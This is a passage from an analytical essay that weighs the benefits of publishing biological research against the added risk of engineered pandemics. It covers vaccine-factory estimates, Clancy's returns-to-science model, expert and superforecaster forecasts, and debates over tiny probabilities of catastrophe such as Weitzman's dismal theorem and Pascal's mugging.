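The left side now includes lives saved in attacks that would have happened anyway, and the right side is smaller because the defence also helps victims of the extra attacks. If p is 0.3%, the break-even probability rises from 0.01% to 0.0116%, so a defence that fails against engineered agents loses little of its value. It loses far more if attacks are the greater danger. If p is 2% and attacks are ten times as deadly as natural epidemics, the break-even probability is 0.011% a year for a defence that works against both and 0.001% for one that works only against natural epidemics.

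### What a real defence would be worth

A fraction like 0.5% means little without something to compare it with. Glennerster and colleagues estimated the value of building vaccine factories before the next pandemic. They took Marani and colleagues' distribution of epidemic intensity, used the past 20 years to estimate how often epidemics now occur, and valued each life at $1.3 million. After adding lost economic output and schooling, they estimated that pandemics will cost the world an average of $712 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths.

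Their programme would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would let the world vaccinate 70% of its people against a new virus within six months. They compared it with building factories as fast as possible, but only once the pandemic has begun. The programme's estimated benefit therefore comes only from reaching 70% about seven months sooner. That head start is worth $539 billion, or $504 billion after costs. Since they expected the next major pandemic to cost $8.4 trillion in present value, the programme would prevent about 6.4% of the loss.

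Pandemic intensity was capped at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people per year, the highest credible figure for the 1918 influenza. Changing the cap shows how the benefit of a proportional defence depends on the severity of the worst pandemic considered.

| Most intense pandemic allowed (deaths per 1,000 people per year) | Expected losses a year | Net gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | $494 billion | $402 billion |
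| 17.8 | $712 billion | $504 billion |
| 35.6 | $836 billion | $624 billion |
| No cap short of extinction | $1,486 billion | $1,255 billion |

Without the cap, losses double and the gain from the programme more than doubles. A fixed gain would have been the same in every row. But this is only an illustration, not a test, because the model assumes that vaccines remove the same share of the harm in every pandemic large enough to prompt a global campaign, and that nothing breaks down in the worst ones.

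Nearly all of the increase comes from deaths. Removing the cap raises expected losses of economic output only from $112 billion to $118 billion a year, because across the five epidemics for which Glennerster and colleagues had data, a tenfold rise in deaths went with a threefold rise in lost output. A defence that mainly keeps shops and schools open is therefore closer to a fixed gain than one that keeps people alive.

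The case for the factories is strong even if these estimates are far off. The programme's benefits would still exceed its costs if pandemics were only a tenth as likely as the model assumes. Glennerster, Che and colleagues estimate that it would cost $4,000 per year of life saved, counting only the deaths it prevents.

A single paper seems to contribute little by comparison. If a seven-month head start prevents 6.4% of the loss, each day prevents roughly 0.03%. A method would then have to bring mass vaccination forward by about 16 days to prevent 0.5%, which would be an extraordinary result for one paper. With λ at 2%, a method that brings vaccination forward by one day would offset an added chance of attack of only 0.0006% a year, or one extra attack in about 170,000 years.

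An AI model that helps thousands of laboratories might do much more. In Righetti's scenario, a more capable AI system adds roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year if the results follow a log-normal distribution. To offset that, the system would have to prevent about 2% of the 2.5 million yearly deaths from natural respiratory pandemics. That is conceivable, since it is nearly a third of what the vaccine programme would achieve, but offsetting the upper end of Righetti's range would require preventing about 12%.

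### Which gains grow with the tail

Few gains are purely fixed or purely proportional.

| Gain | How to value it | Does it grow with the tail? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster diagnosis of everyday illness | Patients treated sooner × lives saved per patient | No |
| Earlier detection of outbreaks | Share of epidemics stopped, plus days gained in the rest | Yes, if someone acts on the warning |
| Vaccine for one known disease | Deaths from that disease × protection | Only through epidemics of that disease |
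| Method that speeds up many vaccines | Days gained × share of deaths prevented per day | Yes, if production keeps pace |
| Basic biology | A share of later gains of every kind | Partly, and after a long delay |

Surveillance can prevent epidemics, and preventing one in 200 saves as many lives as cutting deaths by 0.5% in all of them, provided the ones prevented are typical. They may not be, since slow-spreading outbreaks are the easiest to stop. When an early warning fails to stop an outbreak, the warning's value depends on what people do with the extra time.

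Vaccines show the same pattern. Researchers at Imperial College London modelled a stockpile of vaccines that protect against a whole group of coronaviruses, for use while scientists develop a vaccine for the specific virus. According to CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* (2025), the stockpile could help end outbreaks of slow-spreading viruses but could not contain a fast-spreading one. It would still cut deaths in an average upper-middle-income country by more than half if the specific vaccine took 250 days. For a virus as contagious as smallpox, it would cut them by 43% even with a specific vaccine ready in about 100 days. CEPI, a partnership that funds epidemic vaccines, supported the study and has committed over $200 million to vaccines of this type.

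Reductions of 43% or more are far larger than the 6.4% from the factories, but they apply to only one group of viruses. If that group caused a fifth of all expected epidemic deaths, halving those deaths would reduce the total by 10%. The vaccines would do nothing against an attack with a different kind of agent. The fraction of deaths prevented also varies between countries within one pandemic. The model suggests that, with a moderate stockpile, the vaccines would have prevented 45% of COVID-19 deaths in Iran during the first year and 69% in Bangladesh.

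Other defences depend less on knowing the agent. Glennerster, Che and colleagues note that drugs may work against a broader range of diseases than vaccines, though patients have to know they are infected before they seek treatment. Masks can reduce the spread of any airborne disease. In a trial in Bangladesh, giving communities free surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests by about 11%, although many people didn't wear the masks. A defence like this should work about as well against an engineered airborne agent as a natural one.

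Basic biology is the hardest to value. Williams and colleagues credit gene editing and DNA synthesis with new diagnostic tests, new treatments and much faster vaccine research. COVID-19 vaccines drew on decades of earlier work, but no one could have predicted which papers would matter. An analyst can estimate the value of a whole field more easily than the value of a single result.

### Delay, double counting and safer routes

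An attacker may be able to use a publication at once, while a vaccine or test based on it could take ten years. If another team would otherwise have published the same result later, publishing now brings the danger and the protection forward by the same number of years. The delay then affects how the benefits compare with the harms only if people discount later benefits or the world changes in the meantime. At the 4% annual discount rate that Glennerster and colleagues used, a benefit ten years away counts for about two-thirds as much as an immediate one.

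If nobody else would have found the result, the first ten years carry the danger without any protection. The defence would then work for only 20 of the 30 years, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.01% to 0.0067% a year.

Faster research may also do little to speed up the supply of vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it took about two years from the detection of the virus to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world. Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of that time to expanding production after approval rather than to discovering or testing the vaccines. If production capacity is the main limit, a publication that shortens the design stage by two weeks may bring the last doses forward by much less than two weeks.

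Double counting is also most likely here. Two papers might each claim to save two weeks from a stage that lasts only three. Even without such an overlap, two defences that would each prevent half of all deaths on their own would prevent three-quarters together, because the second works only on the deaths that remain. Adding the percentages instead causes a tiny error for one defence that prevents 0.5% of deaths, but if 300 papers each claimed 0.5%, the total would be 150% of epidemic deaths.

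Glennerster and colleagues guard against this with a parameter for the share of harm that vaccines could still prevent after treatments, contact tracing and other measures have had their effect. They set it at 50%, which also allows for imperfect vaccines and people who refuse them. Raising it from 30% to 70% increases the share of losses that the programme prevents from about 4% to 9%. Any estimate of f for a publication needs a similar discount.

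The benefit should also exclude anything people could gain without the hazardous detail. Suppose a summary of the invented method would let vaccine developers prevent 0.4% of epidemic deaths, and the full protocol would let them prevent 0.5%. Only the extra 0.1 percentage points can justify publishing the protocol, and they offset an added 0.002% annual chance of catastrophe, a fifth of the figure for the whole method. The vaccine factories would prevent more than ten times as many deaths as the full method, without anyone having to publish anything dangerous.

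But a safer alternative counts only if someone will pursue it. Some manufacturers were shutting down COVID-19 vaccine capacity by 2022. If nobody is building factories, it would be wrong to reject a publication because factories could do the same job. But a team can nearly always publish the summary, so it is fair to subtract what the summary alone would achieve from the publication's benefit.

### A comparison with cyberattacks

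In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues estimated the extra harm from public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. They then tested how much of that harm defence could cancel. Their N × P × H formula, applied to ten types of attack, gave a total of $67.9 billion a year in extra harm. About $49.7 billion of this came from common attacks, such as phishing, email fraud, ordinary malware and ransomware aimed at small firms.

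That total ignores any help AI gives to defenders, so they recalculated it with defences that cancel half or all of the harm from common attacks. Cancelling half leaves $43.1 billion. Cancelling all of it leaves about $18 billion, almost entirely from ransomware and data theft at large companies, with only $0.25 billion from the most sophisticated attackers. The $18 billion is many times the $1 billion they used as a reference point for unacceptable harm, so even a complete defence against common attacks did not change their conclusion about public access.

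The inputs are illustrative, and Anterola and colleagues chose the split between common and serious attacks, so the $18 billion is not a measurement. The calculation does show how a defence that stops all of the common attacks but none of the serious ones can be excellent on average and still fail to offset the harm.

A vaccine can be worth having even if no attack ever comes, because it also protects against natural epidemics. Computer networks have no equivalent of natural epidemics, so a cyber defence is valuable only against attackers. But common attacks cause nearly three-quarters of the harm in the cyber estimate, and defenders get constant practice against them. Smaller biological attacks may account for very little of the harm, depending on the tail exponent. Preventing every attack that kills fewer than a million people would remove 97% of the expected deaths from mass-casualty attacks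 if the exponent is 1.5, but only 3% if it is 0.62.

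## Weighing all of science against engineered pandemics

A single paper usually adds little to the world's defences, but millions of papers together have made people much healthier and richer. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy compared that benefit with the danger that research will make engineered pandemics easier to start. Clancy ran a programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy that aimed to make science more effective. Improvements such as better peer review would speed up research of every kind, including research that could help an attacker.

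### A year of science or a year's delay

Clancy supposed that biology will eventually become easy enough for small groups, or even individuals, to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. From then on, in what Clancy called the "time of perils", everyone has an extra yearly chance d of dying in an engineered pandemic. Pausing all science for a year would postpone the time of perils by a year, but people would lose whatever that year's research would have discovered.

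Delaying a danger has some value even if it seems certain to come. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Clancy imagined that faster science brings a cheap genetic engineering tool in year nine instead of year ten. If an advanced AI system that can supply a defence arrives in year ten, the world has gone through a year of danger it could have avoided altogether.

Clancy introduced the calculation with a parent whose child is born just as the time of perils begins. The child and a future grandchild each have a lifetime's welfare, U. An extra year of peril has a chance d of killing the child, in which case the grandchild never exists, so it costs 2dU. A year of science raises the grandchild's welfare by a fraction x through higher income and a fraction y through longer life. The two sides are equal when

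2 × d × U = (x + y) × U, or d = (x + y) / 2

To combine income and health, Clancy used a scale on which a year of healthy life at today's income is worth 2, and each 1% rise in income adds about 0.01. Saving one year of life is then worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. Clancy estimated that a year of science permanently raises incomes by 0.25%, so x is 0.0025 / 2, or about 0.125%. Life expectancy has been rising by about a third of a year every year, and he credited science with 56% of that. Dividing science's share by a life of 72.8 years gives a y of about 0.26%. The break-even value of d is therefore about 0.19% a year.

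Science does well in this comparison because it adds only one year of danger, while later generations keep the benefits. If the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, the break-even value rises to 0.26%. By contrast, the rule for the invented publication, B > Δp × E[H], assumes that the added danger lasts as long as the benefit. Clancy's approach suits knowledge that someone would have discovered soon anyway.

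### Long delays and a 2% discount

The full model covers everyone alive now and in the future, and its delays favour caution. Clancy estimated that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person, whereas a pandemic would spread around the world in weeks or months. In the main version, the time of perils begins after 15 years and the benefits of this year's science arrive after 74.

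Clancy also discounted the future by 2% a year, though he didn't think future people matter less. The 2% is his estimate of the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict what science will do. That chance consists of 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.3% for some other major economic break, and 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI. At this rate, a benefit 74 years away keeps 22% of its weight, and a harm 15 years away keeps 74%.

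The result depends heavily on this rate. If the yearly chance of such a change were 5%, perhaps because transformative AI is closer than Clancy assumed, the benefit would keep only 2% of its weight and the harm 46%. Someone who expects the world to change soon should therefore give less weight to benefits that take 75 years to arrive.

### Forecasts from the 2022 tournament

Clancy estimated the size of the danger using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About 170 people took part, roughly half superforecasters and half experts in relevant subjects. They made forecasts alone, debated within their own group and then with the other, and revised their answers. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions also rewarded people for predicting one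 another's forecasts.

Participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives the final medians, followed by two figures Clancy derived from them.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| By 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| By 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
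| Natural pathogen kills over 1% by 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Added yearly chance of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |

Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, while up to 89 superforecasters answered the same questions. Clancy derived the bottom two rows from a follow-up survey and several assumptions, such as that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average. In a world of 8 billion people, the added chance of death amounts to about 170,000 expected deaths a year using the superforecasters' figures and 3.1 million using the experts'.

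The experts and superforecasters disagree more about larger catastrophes, and most about extinction, where evidence is scarcest. The experts' estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 is 2.6 times the superforecasters'. Their estimate of added mortality is about eight times as high, excluding extinction, and their estimate of extinction risk is about 140 times as high. Extinction accounts for about three-fifths of the experts' added mortality but less than a tenth of the superforecasters'.

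The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with later ones. Clancy converted them into a yearly chance of 0.18% before 2030 for an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. The median expert in the 2025 survey on AI gave 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000. Together, these figures imply that more than half of such epidemics would go on to kill 80 million people. With Cirillo and Taleb's exponent of 0.62, only about one in 60 would. The medians come from different panels, but at least one of them is probably unreliable.

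Clancy considered the tournament the best source available but stressed that even the best forecasts may be wrong. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock helped run the tournament. Before it began, they and Atanasov had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes.

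### The result without extinction

Clancy expressed the value of science as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He ran the calculation with two models of health.

| | Simple health model | More realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | 326 | 68 |
| Experts' forecasts | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even added mortality a year | 0.1545% | 0.1315% |

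In the simple model, a year without science slightly lowers the population's growth rate forever, and the loss compounds. People who are never born also count as a loss equal to people who die early. In the more realistic version, the number of births each year is fixed and further medical gains gradually become harder to achieve. These assumptions cut the value of science by about four-fifths but hardly change the break-even point, partly because the benefit of delaying the danger shrinks too. In this version, only people already alive when the danger would have begun benefit from the delay.

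The benefits of science outweigh its harms in both versions unless the time of perils adds roughly 0.15% a year to everyone's chance of death. That would be about 12 million deaths a year, equivalent to losing half of humanity every 320 years. The experts' forecast is about a quarter of that, and the superforecasters' is far lower. If the time of perils would begin next year unless science paused, the simple model's break-even point falls only to 0.132%.

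### Adding extinction

Those results count the people extinction would kill but not the later generations it would prevent. To include them, Clancy measured the value of the long-run future in years of current world welfare, meaning the welfare of everyone now alive for one year. He then calculated how valuable the future would have to be for the added extinction risk to cancel the benefits of science.

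With the experts' forecasts and the more realistic health model, Clancy's figures imply that a year of science is worth a net 0.0215 years of current world welfare, or about eight days. The value is small because most of the benefits are far in the future. Dividing 0.0215 by the experts' yearly extinction risk of 0.0229% gives a threshold of about 95 years of current world welfare. If the future is worth more than that, it is better to delay science by a year.

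The threshold is about 19,000 years with the superforecasters' figures. The simple health model, in which science is worth more, raises it to 472 years for the experts and 91,000 for the superforecasters. The threshold therefore depends much more on the choice of forecasting group, which changes it about 200-fold, than on the choice of health model, which changes it about fivefold.

Many people would expect human civilisation to last more than 95 years, so the experts' forecasts seem to favour a pause. Clancy mentioned that the economist Tyler Cowen once said Earth would have about 10 billion people for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view would take the risk seriously if the experts were right, but might not worry much if the superforecasters were. On Clancy's scale, people ten times as rich as today also have 2.2 times as much welfare, so a civilisation that rich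 would reach either threshold in about half the time.

### Discounting the long-run future

The value of the future depends heavily on the discount rate. This table applies Clancy's formula for a constant population whose income grows by 1% a year, and compares the result with the thresholds from the more realistic health model.

| Yearly discount rate | Worth of the future, in years of current world welfare | Better choice on the experts' forecasts | Better choice on the superforecasters' forecasts |
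|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62 | Science | Science |
| 1.1% | 130 | Delay | Science |
| 0.2% | 1,750 | Delay | Science |
| 0.01% | 510,000 | Delay | Delay |

The 1.1% rate was the lowest long-run rate in Circular A-4, the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and an earlier Open Philanthropy report used 0.2% to value research. Neither rate is unusual, and the experts' forecasts favour delay at both. The 510,000 figure is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from assuming that incomes keep growing for many thousands of years. Without growth, the future would be worth 10,000 years at the same rate, and the superforecasters' forecasts would favour science over delay.

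Economists often discount future money because future people will probably be richer and an extra dollar will do them less good, but that is no reason to discount their lives. Another reason for discounting is that civilisation might end anyway. If it had a constant 0.2% chance of ending each year, an analyst should discount later years at 0.2% a year, because people may not be there to enjoy them.

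Clancy also suggested that we might discount the distant future because we know so little about it. This reason applies more to the benefits of science than to extinction. Nobody can tell what this year's discoveries will do for people in 500 years, but if humanity dies out this century, we know there will be no people then. We can therefore consistently use a high discount rate for the benefits and a much lower one for extinction. LawAI, a legal research organisation, made a similar distinction in its comments on Circular A-4, recommending a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects.

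Any constant rate also has strange consequences over long periods. At 1.4%, the rate that exactly meets the experts' 95-year threshold, the welfare of someone living 1,000 years from now counts for less than a millionth as much as ours. But with no discounting, remote possibilities can determine the result. In Clancy's example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a galactic civilisation with a billion times today's population, lasting billions of years, is worth at least a million years of current welfare, which exceeds every threshold in the model.

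The lowest discount rate largely determines the result of averaging over several. An analyst who thinks 2% and 0.2% equally likely should value the future at about 900 years, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate. Uncertainty about the discount rate has the same effect as uncertainty about the tail exponent.

### Too late, or racing to safety

The analysis so far assumes that each year of science brings the danger a year closer. Clancy doubted this for two reasons. One is that the necessary discoveries may already be published, so that attackers need only better AI to use them. Pausing science would then not delay the danger, and science would be worth doing at any level of risk.

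The other reason is that science may end the time of perils. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that a richer society spends more on safety, so faster growth could mean fewer dangerous years. Suppose the time of perils would last 30 years and only research can end it. Research that is 10% faster throughout would shorten it to about 27 years, and by the experts' figures the total risk of extinction would fall from 0.69% to 0.62%.

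There is some evidence that scientists respond quickly to new threats. About 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned COVID-19, and US funding for infectious disease research rose sharply in response to AIDS and again when the government feared bioterrorism. Clancy reasoned that scientists would respond just as fast to engineered pandemics. After he adjusted for the chance that AI transforms the world first, the experts' forecasts implied that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic would fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century. The superforecasters' forecasts implied a smaller fall, from 0.06% to 0.05%. But the tournament results don't show whether the forecasters expected science to cause the decline.

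Research has to be very good at reducing risk for the race to be worthwhile. If the time of perils has a 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average, so one extra year adds 2% to the total danger. To cancel this, an extra year's worth of research would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% for the whole period. Clancy estimated that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%. If research cut extinction risk by the same proportion, it would fall well short. To do enough, scientists would have to concentrate on this threat or solve it outright.

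### Clancy's verdict and his reviewers

Clancy concluded that faster science is more than 90% likely to be good for the world. He gave a 25% chance that the experts are closer to the truth than the superforecasters. If the experts are closer, he gave a 50% chance that the danger won't arrive without further discoveries in biology, and another 50% chance that faster science can't reduce the danger. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

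Clancy acknowledged that a 6% chance doesn't settle the matter by expected value. Multiplying it by the experts' extinction risk gives a threshold for the value of the future of about 2,000 years of current welfare, close to the 1,750 years that a 0.2% discount rate implies. This leaves out the equally likely cases in which faster science lowers the risk, and including them would raise the threshold or remove it. Clancy declined to make such a calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate far beyond historical experience. He preferred to treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals and fund both, just as a government might cut taxes to promote growth while subsidising clean energy.

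That conclusion depends a good deal on trusting the superforecasters. Clancy noted that people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. But people can be good at predicting others' forecasts without being good at predicting events.

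Clancy also suspected that the experts were generally pessimistic. The organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, compared with the median superforecaster's 1%. Participants who worried most about AI also put the chance of a disaster from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for those who worried least. Clancy thought that pessimists might be drawn to study catastrophes, whereas superforecasters learn from their mistakes. But a superforecaster who puts the chance of a rare disaster at 0.01% when it is really 0.1% will almost never discover the error.

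Clancy's remaining evidence was a 2014 report in which experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their central estimates added up to 2.75 expected attacks, and apparently only one happened. This is very weak evidence of bias, because even if 2.75 was correct, there was about a 24% chance of one attack or none.

In 2024 the Unjournal, which pays experts to review research publicly, commissioned three evaluations of Clancy's work, including *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”* (Hinge, 2024) and *Evaluation 3 of “The Returns to Science”* (Lewis, 2024). Gregory Lewis was also the lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Clancy responded the following month in *Authors’ response to Unjournal evaluations of “The Returns to Science”* (2024). The Unjournal's later *Grant Proposal* summarises the reviewers' main criticisms, which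 were that Clancy had neglected risks from AI while counting all the benefits of science, had not treated or justified the discount rate consistently, and had not given convincing grounds for preferring the superforecasters.

The original report justified leaving out AI by arguing that companies, not universities, drive its progress. This is only a partial answer, because Clancy himself described in an interview with 80,000 Hours how chips developed for video games and text that people had put online for other reasons were later used to build large language models. An analysis that credits research with distant benefits should also hold it partly responsible for distant dangers. The criticism about discounting seems right too, since Clancy removed the far future from the main model because nobody can predict it, then had to put it back to assess extinction.

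### What the average means for one paper

It would be better to speed up only the safe parts of science, but the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that technology's reach had grown until its misuse in one country could endanger all the others, and that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs". Judging from past attempts to keep military science apart from open science, he thought such a separation lasts perhaps five years. He also thought a general ban on new technology would be contrary to the spirit of the industrial age, so the remaining option was to adapt to each danger as it came.

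Clancy replied that a few years' separation could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. He also thought funders could sometimes tell a risky project from a safe one. His model is meant for policies that would speed up good and bad research alike, such as easier immigration for scientists.

The average effect of science is a poor guide to the effect of a single paper. Suppose a year of science consists of 3 million papers of equal value. On the superforecasters' figures and the more realistic health model, the benefits of a year of science are about 63 times the harm from bringing the time of perils a year closer, leaving aside extinction's effect on later generations. Each paper could then bring it about 11 minutes closer before doing more harm than good. On the experts' figures, the limit is about 36 seconds. Most papers don't bring it closer at all, so science as a whole can be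 very beneficial even if a few papers do more harm than good.

The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical method that saves 50 lives a year. If publishing it brings the time of perils one day closer, that adds about 460 expected deaths on the superforecasters' figures and 8,500 on the experts'. The method would have to save lives for about nine years to offset the first figure and 170 years to offset the second. If another team would have published it two years later anyway, publishing early would save only 100 more lives and would be a mistake on either forecast.

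Clancy wrote that the danger can usually be set aside when judging a plan to speed up science, except in fields where the risks are unusually salient, such as gain-of-function research. But it is hard to recognise a paper that moves the date by a day, because no forecast is nearly that precise.

Counting future generations makes the exception much harder to meet. The experts' figures imply that one extra day of peril carries a one-in-1.6-million chance of extinction. If the future is worth 1,750 years of current world welfare, the expected loss is equivalent to about 9 million years of healthy life. Saving 50 people a year, each with 40 years left to live, would take more than 4,000 years to offset that loss.

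## Whether tiny probabilities of enormous harm should decide

If we count future generations, a one-in-1.6-million chance of extinction can outweigh 50 lives saved every year for more than 4,000 years. Many people would accept each step of that calculation and still refuse to base a decision on such a remote possibility. The underlying argument is that if choices should follow expected value, and the average harm of an attack comes mostly from extreme events, then a tiny chance of an extreme event can outweigh any ordinary benefit.

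In the invented example, the claim about extreme events holds when the tail exponent is 0.62 and fails when it is 1.5. The word "any" is also correct only if harm has no upper limit. If no attack can kill more than 8.2 billion people, a method that saves 50 lives a year is worth publishing even if it adds a yearly chance of one in 170 million that everyone dies. Valuing the future at 1,750 years of current world welfare lowers the acceptable chance to about one in 7 billion. Smaller risks than these would not change the decision. The argument has a limited version, in which remote risks count in proportion to their size, and an unlimited version, in which no risk is too remote to be decisive if the harm is large enough.

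### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) gives the best-known mathematical form of the unlimited version. Under the assumptions of its "dismal theorem," a society should give up an infinite amount today to guarantee itself one more unit of consumption in the future.

Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve whose width people must estimate from past observations. However many observations they have, there is still some chance that the true width is much greater than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to the impoverished survivors grows exponentially. For large enough disasters, that value grows faster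 than the probability falls, even after a thousand observations.

Weitzman's theorem assumes that people must learn the width from limited data, cannot rule out very large values beforehand, and know nothing else that limits the damage. Its final assumption is that relative risk aversion stays above some positive level all the way down to zero consumption. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer. At a value of 2, halving someone's consumption makes another unit four times as valuable.

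Weitzman did not think the infinity itself was the problem. He removed it by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on how much the society values its survival. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation, and relative risk aversion is 2. A society that values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption would give up 83% of that consumption to remove the risk, compared with 33% for one that values its survival at 100 times its consumption.

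Similarly, a cap on deaths in the invented example replaces an infinite average with 690,000, but the average then depends on the cap. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to the particular mathematics.

He was less sure how to use the theorem. He wondered whether taking it too literally would "freeze all progress", and he advised against both abandoning cost-benefit analysis and carrying on as usual. He listed biotechnology and pandemics among perhaps half a dozen risks whose worst cases might be comparable to those of climate change. But he thought genetically modified crops were much less worrying than climate change, because countless genetic combinations have already been through natural selection. This argument offers some reassurance about accidents with crops, but much less about people who intend harm.

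### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the dismal theorem holds only under special conditions on both preferences and tails. He imagined officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build. If they plan for the worst earthquake in a century, they might choose 100 metres. They then repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. The distance may hardly change, or it may grow for a while and then level off. The dismal theorem describes the case in which it keeps growing, which Nordhaus called strong tail dominance.

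Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society with that utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely so.

On tails, he used a simpler model. Let γ be relative risk aversion, and suppose that the probability density of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Weitzman's measure is then finite if

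γ < 1 + k

With γ at 2, it is finite if k is 1.5 and infinite if k is 0.5, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that γ would have to be about 4 or more for it to be infinite, which is higher than people's usual risk aversion. This evidence has the same weakness as the list of historical epidemics, because it includes wars and collapses in commodity prices but nothing close to the end of civilisation.

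Nordhaus also noted that an upper limit on the uncertain quantity can rule out strong tail dominance. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the invented publication. But the tail can still matter a great deal. With an exponent of 0.62, the break-even probability is 2.2% a year if the team considers only attacks that kill up to 10,000 people, and 0.24% if it considers attacks that kill up to a million. It settles at 0.007% only when the team includes attacks that kill billions.

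Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. His most useful point for a decision about publishing is that the theorem does not take policy into account. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, the enormous harm they might do would be irrelevant to decisions about asteroid defence. Similarly, if a publication helps only beginners, who could cause only small outbreaks, the attacks that only a state could carry out should not count against publishing it. The calculation should use the average toll of the extra attacks that publication would add, and their tail may be thinner than the tail for attacks in general.

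### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In 2009 Bostrom described a case known as Pascal's mugging. A mugger with no weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to come back the next day with a magical reward. Even if the man puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion, the mugger can offer a reward worth more than a quadrillion wallets. Someone who maximizes expected value and thinks rewards can be arbitrarily valuable seems obliged to hand over the wallet.

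The general principle behind this result is called fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite benefit, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the benefit for certain. In one example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible.

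Someone who warns against a publication can't threaten as much harm as the mugger can, because the warning can't involve more than 8.2 billion deaths. Counting future generations raises that limit and makes the argument much harder to contain. The mugger also has no evidence. Without evidence, the claim that a paper might contribute to extinction is no more credible than the claim that it might prevent extinction. The two roughly cancel unless there is evidence of uplift or evidence that the paper would help people make vaccines.

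Physicists faced a real decision of this kind over a particle collider that opened at Brookhaven, in New York State, in 2000. Some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert the whole Earth into a small sphere of strange matter. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of Richard Posner's book on catastrophes, describes the risk assessments. One team calculated that the yearly chance was at most one in 500 million, and another calculated at most one in 500,000. With 6 billion people alive, that means at most 12 or 12,000 expected deaths a year, respectively.

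Those totals would be misleading, because the teams had calculated upper bounds, the highest risks consistent with the evidence. Most experts thought the true risk was far lower. Similarly, 80 years without a mass-casualty biological attack are consistent with a yearly chance of up to 4%, but that is no reason to use 4% in the calculation.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, which would avoid the mugging. He drew this conclusion partly from the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, although half of all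 players win only $2. Monton objects that people who maximise expected utility in gambles like this game will very probably end up needlessly poor. Attacks with a tail exponent of 1 follow the same pattern as the game, since each tenfold range of death tolls adds the same amount to the average.

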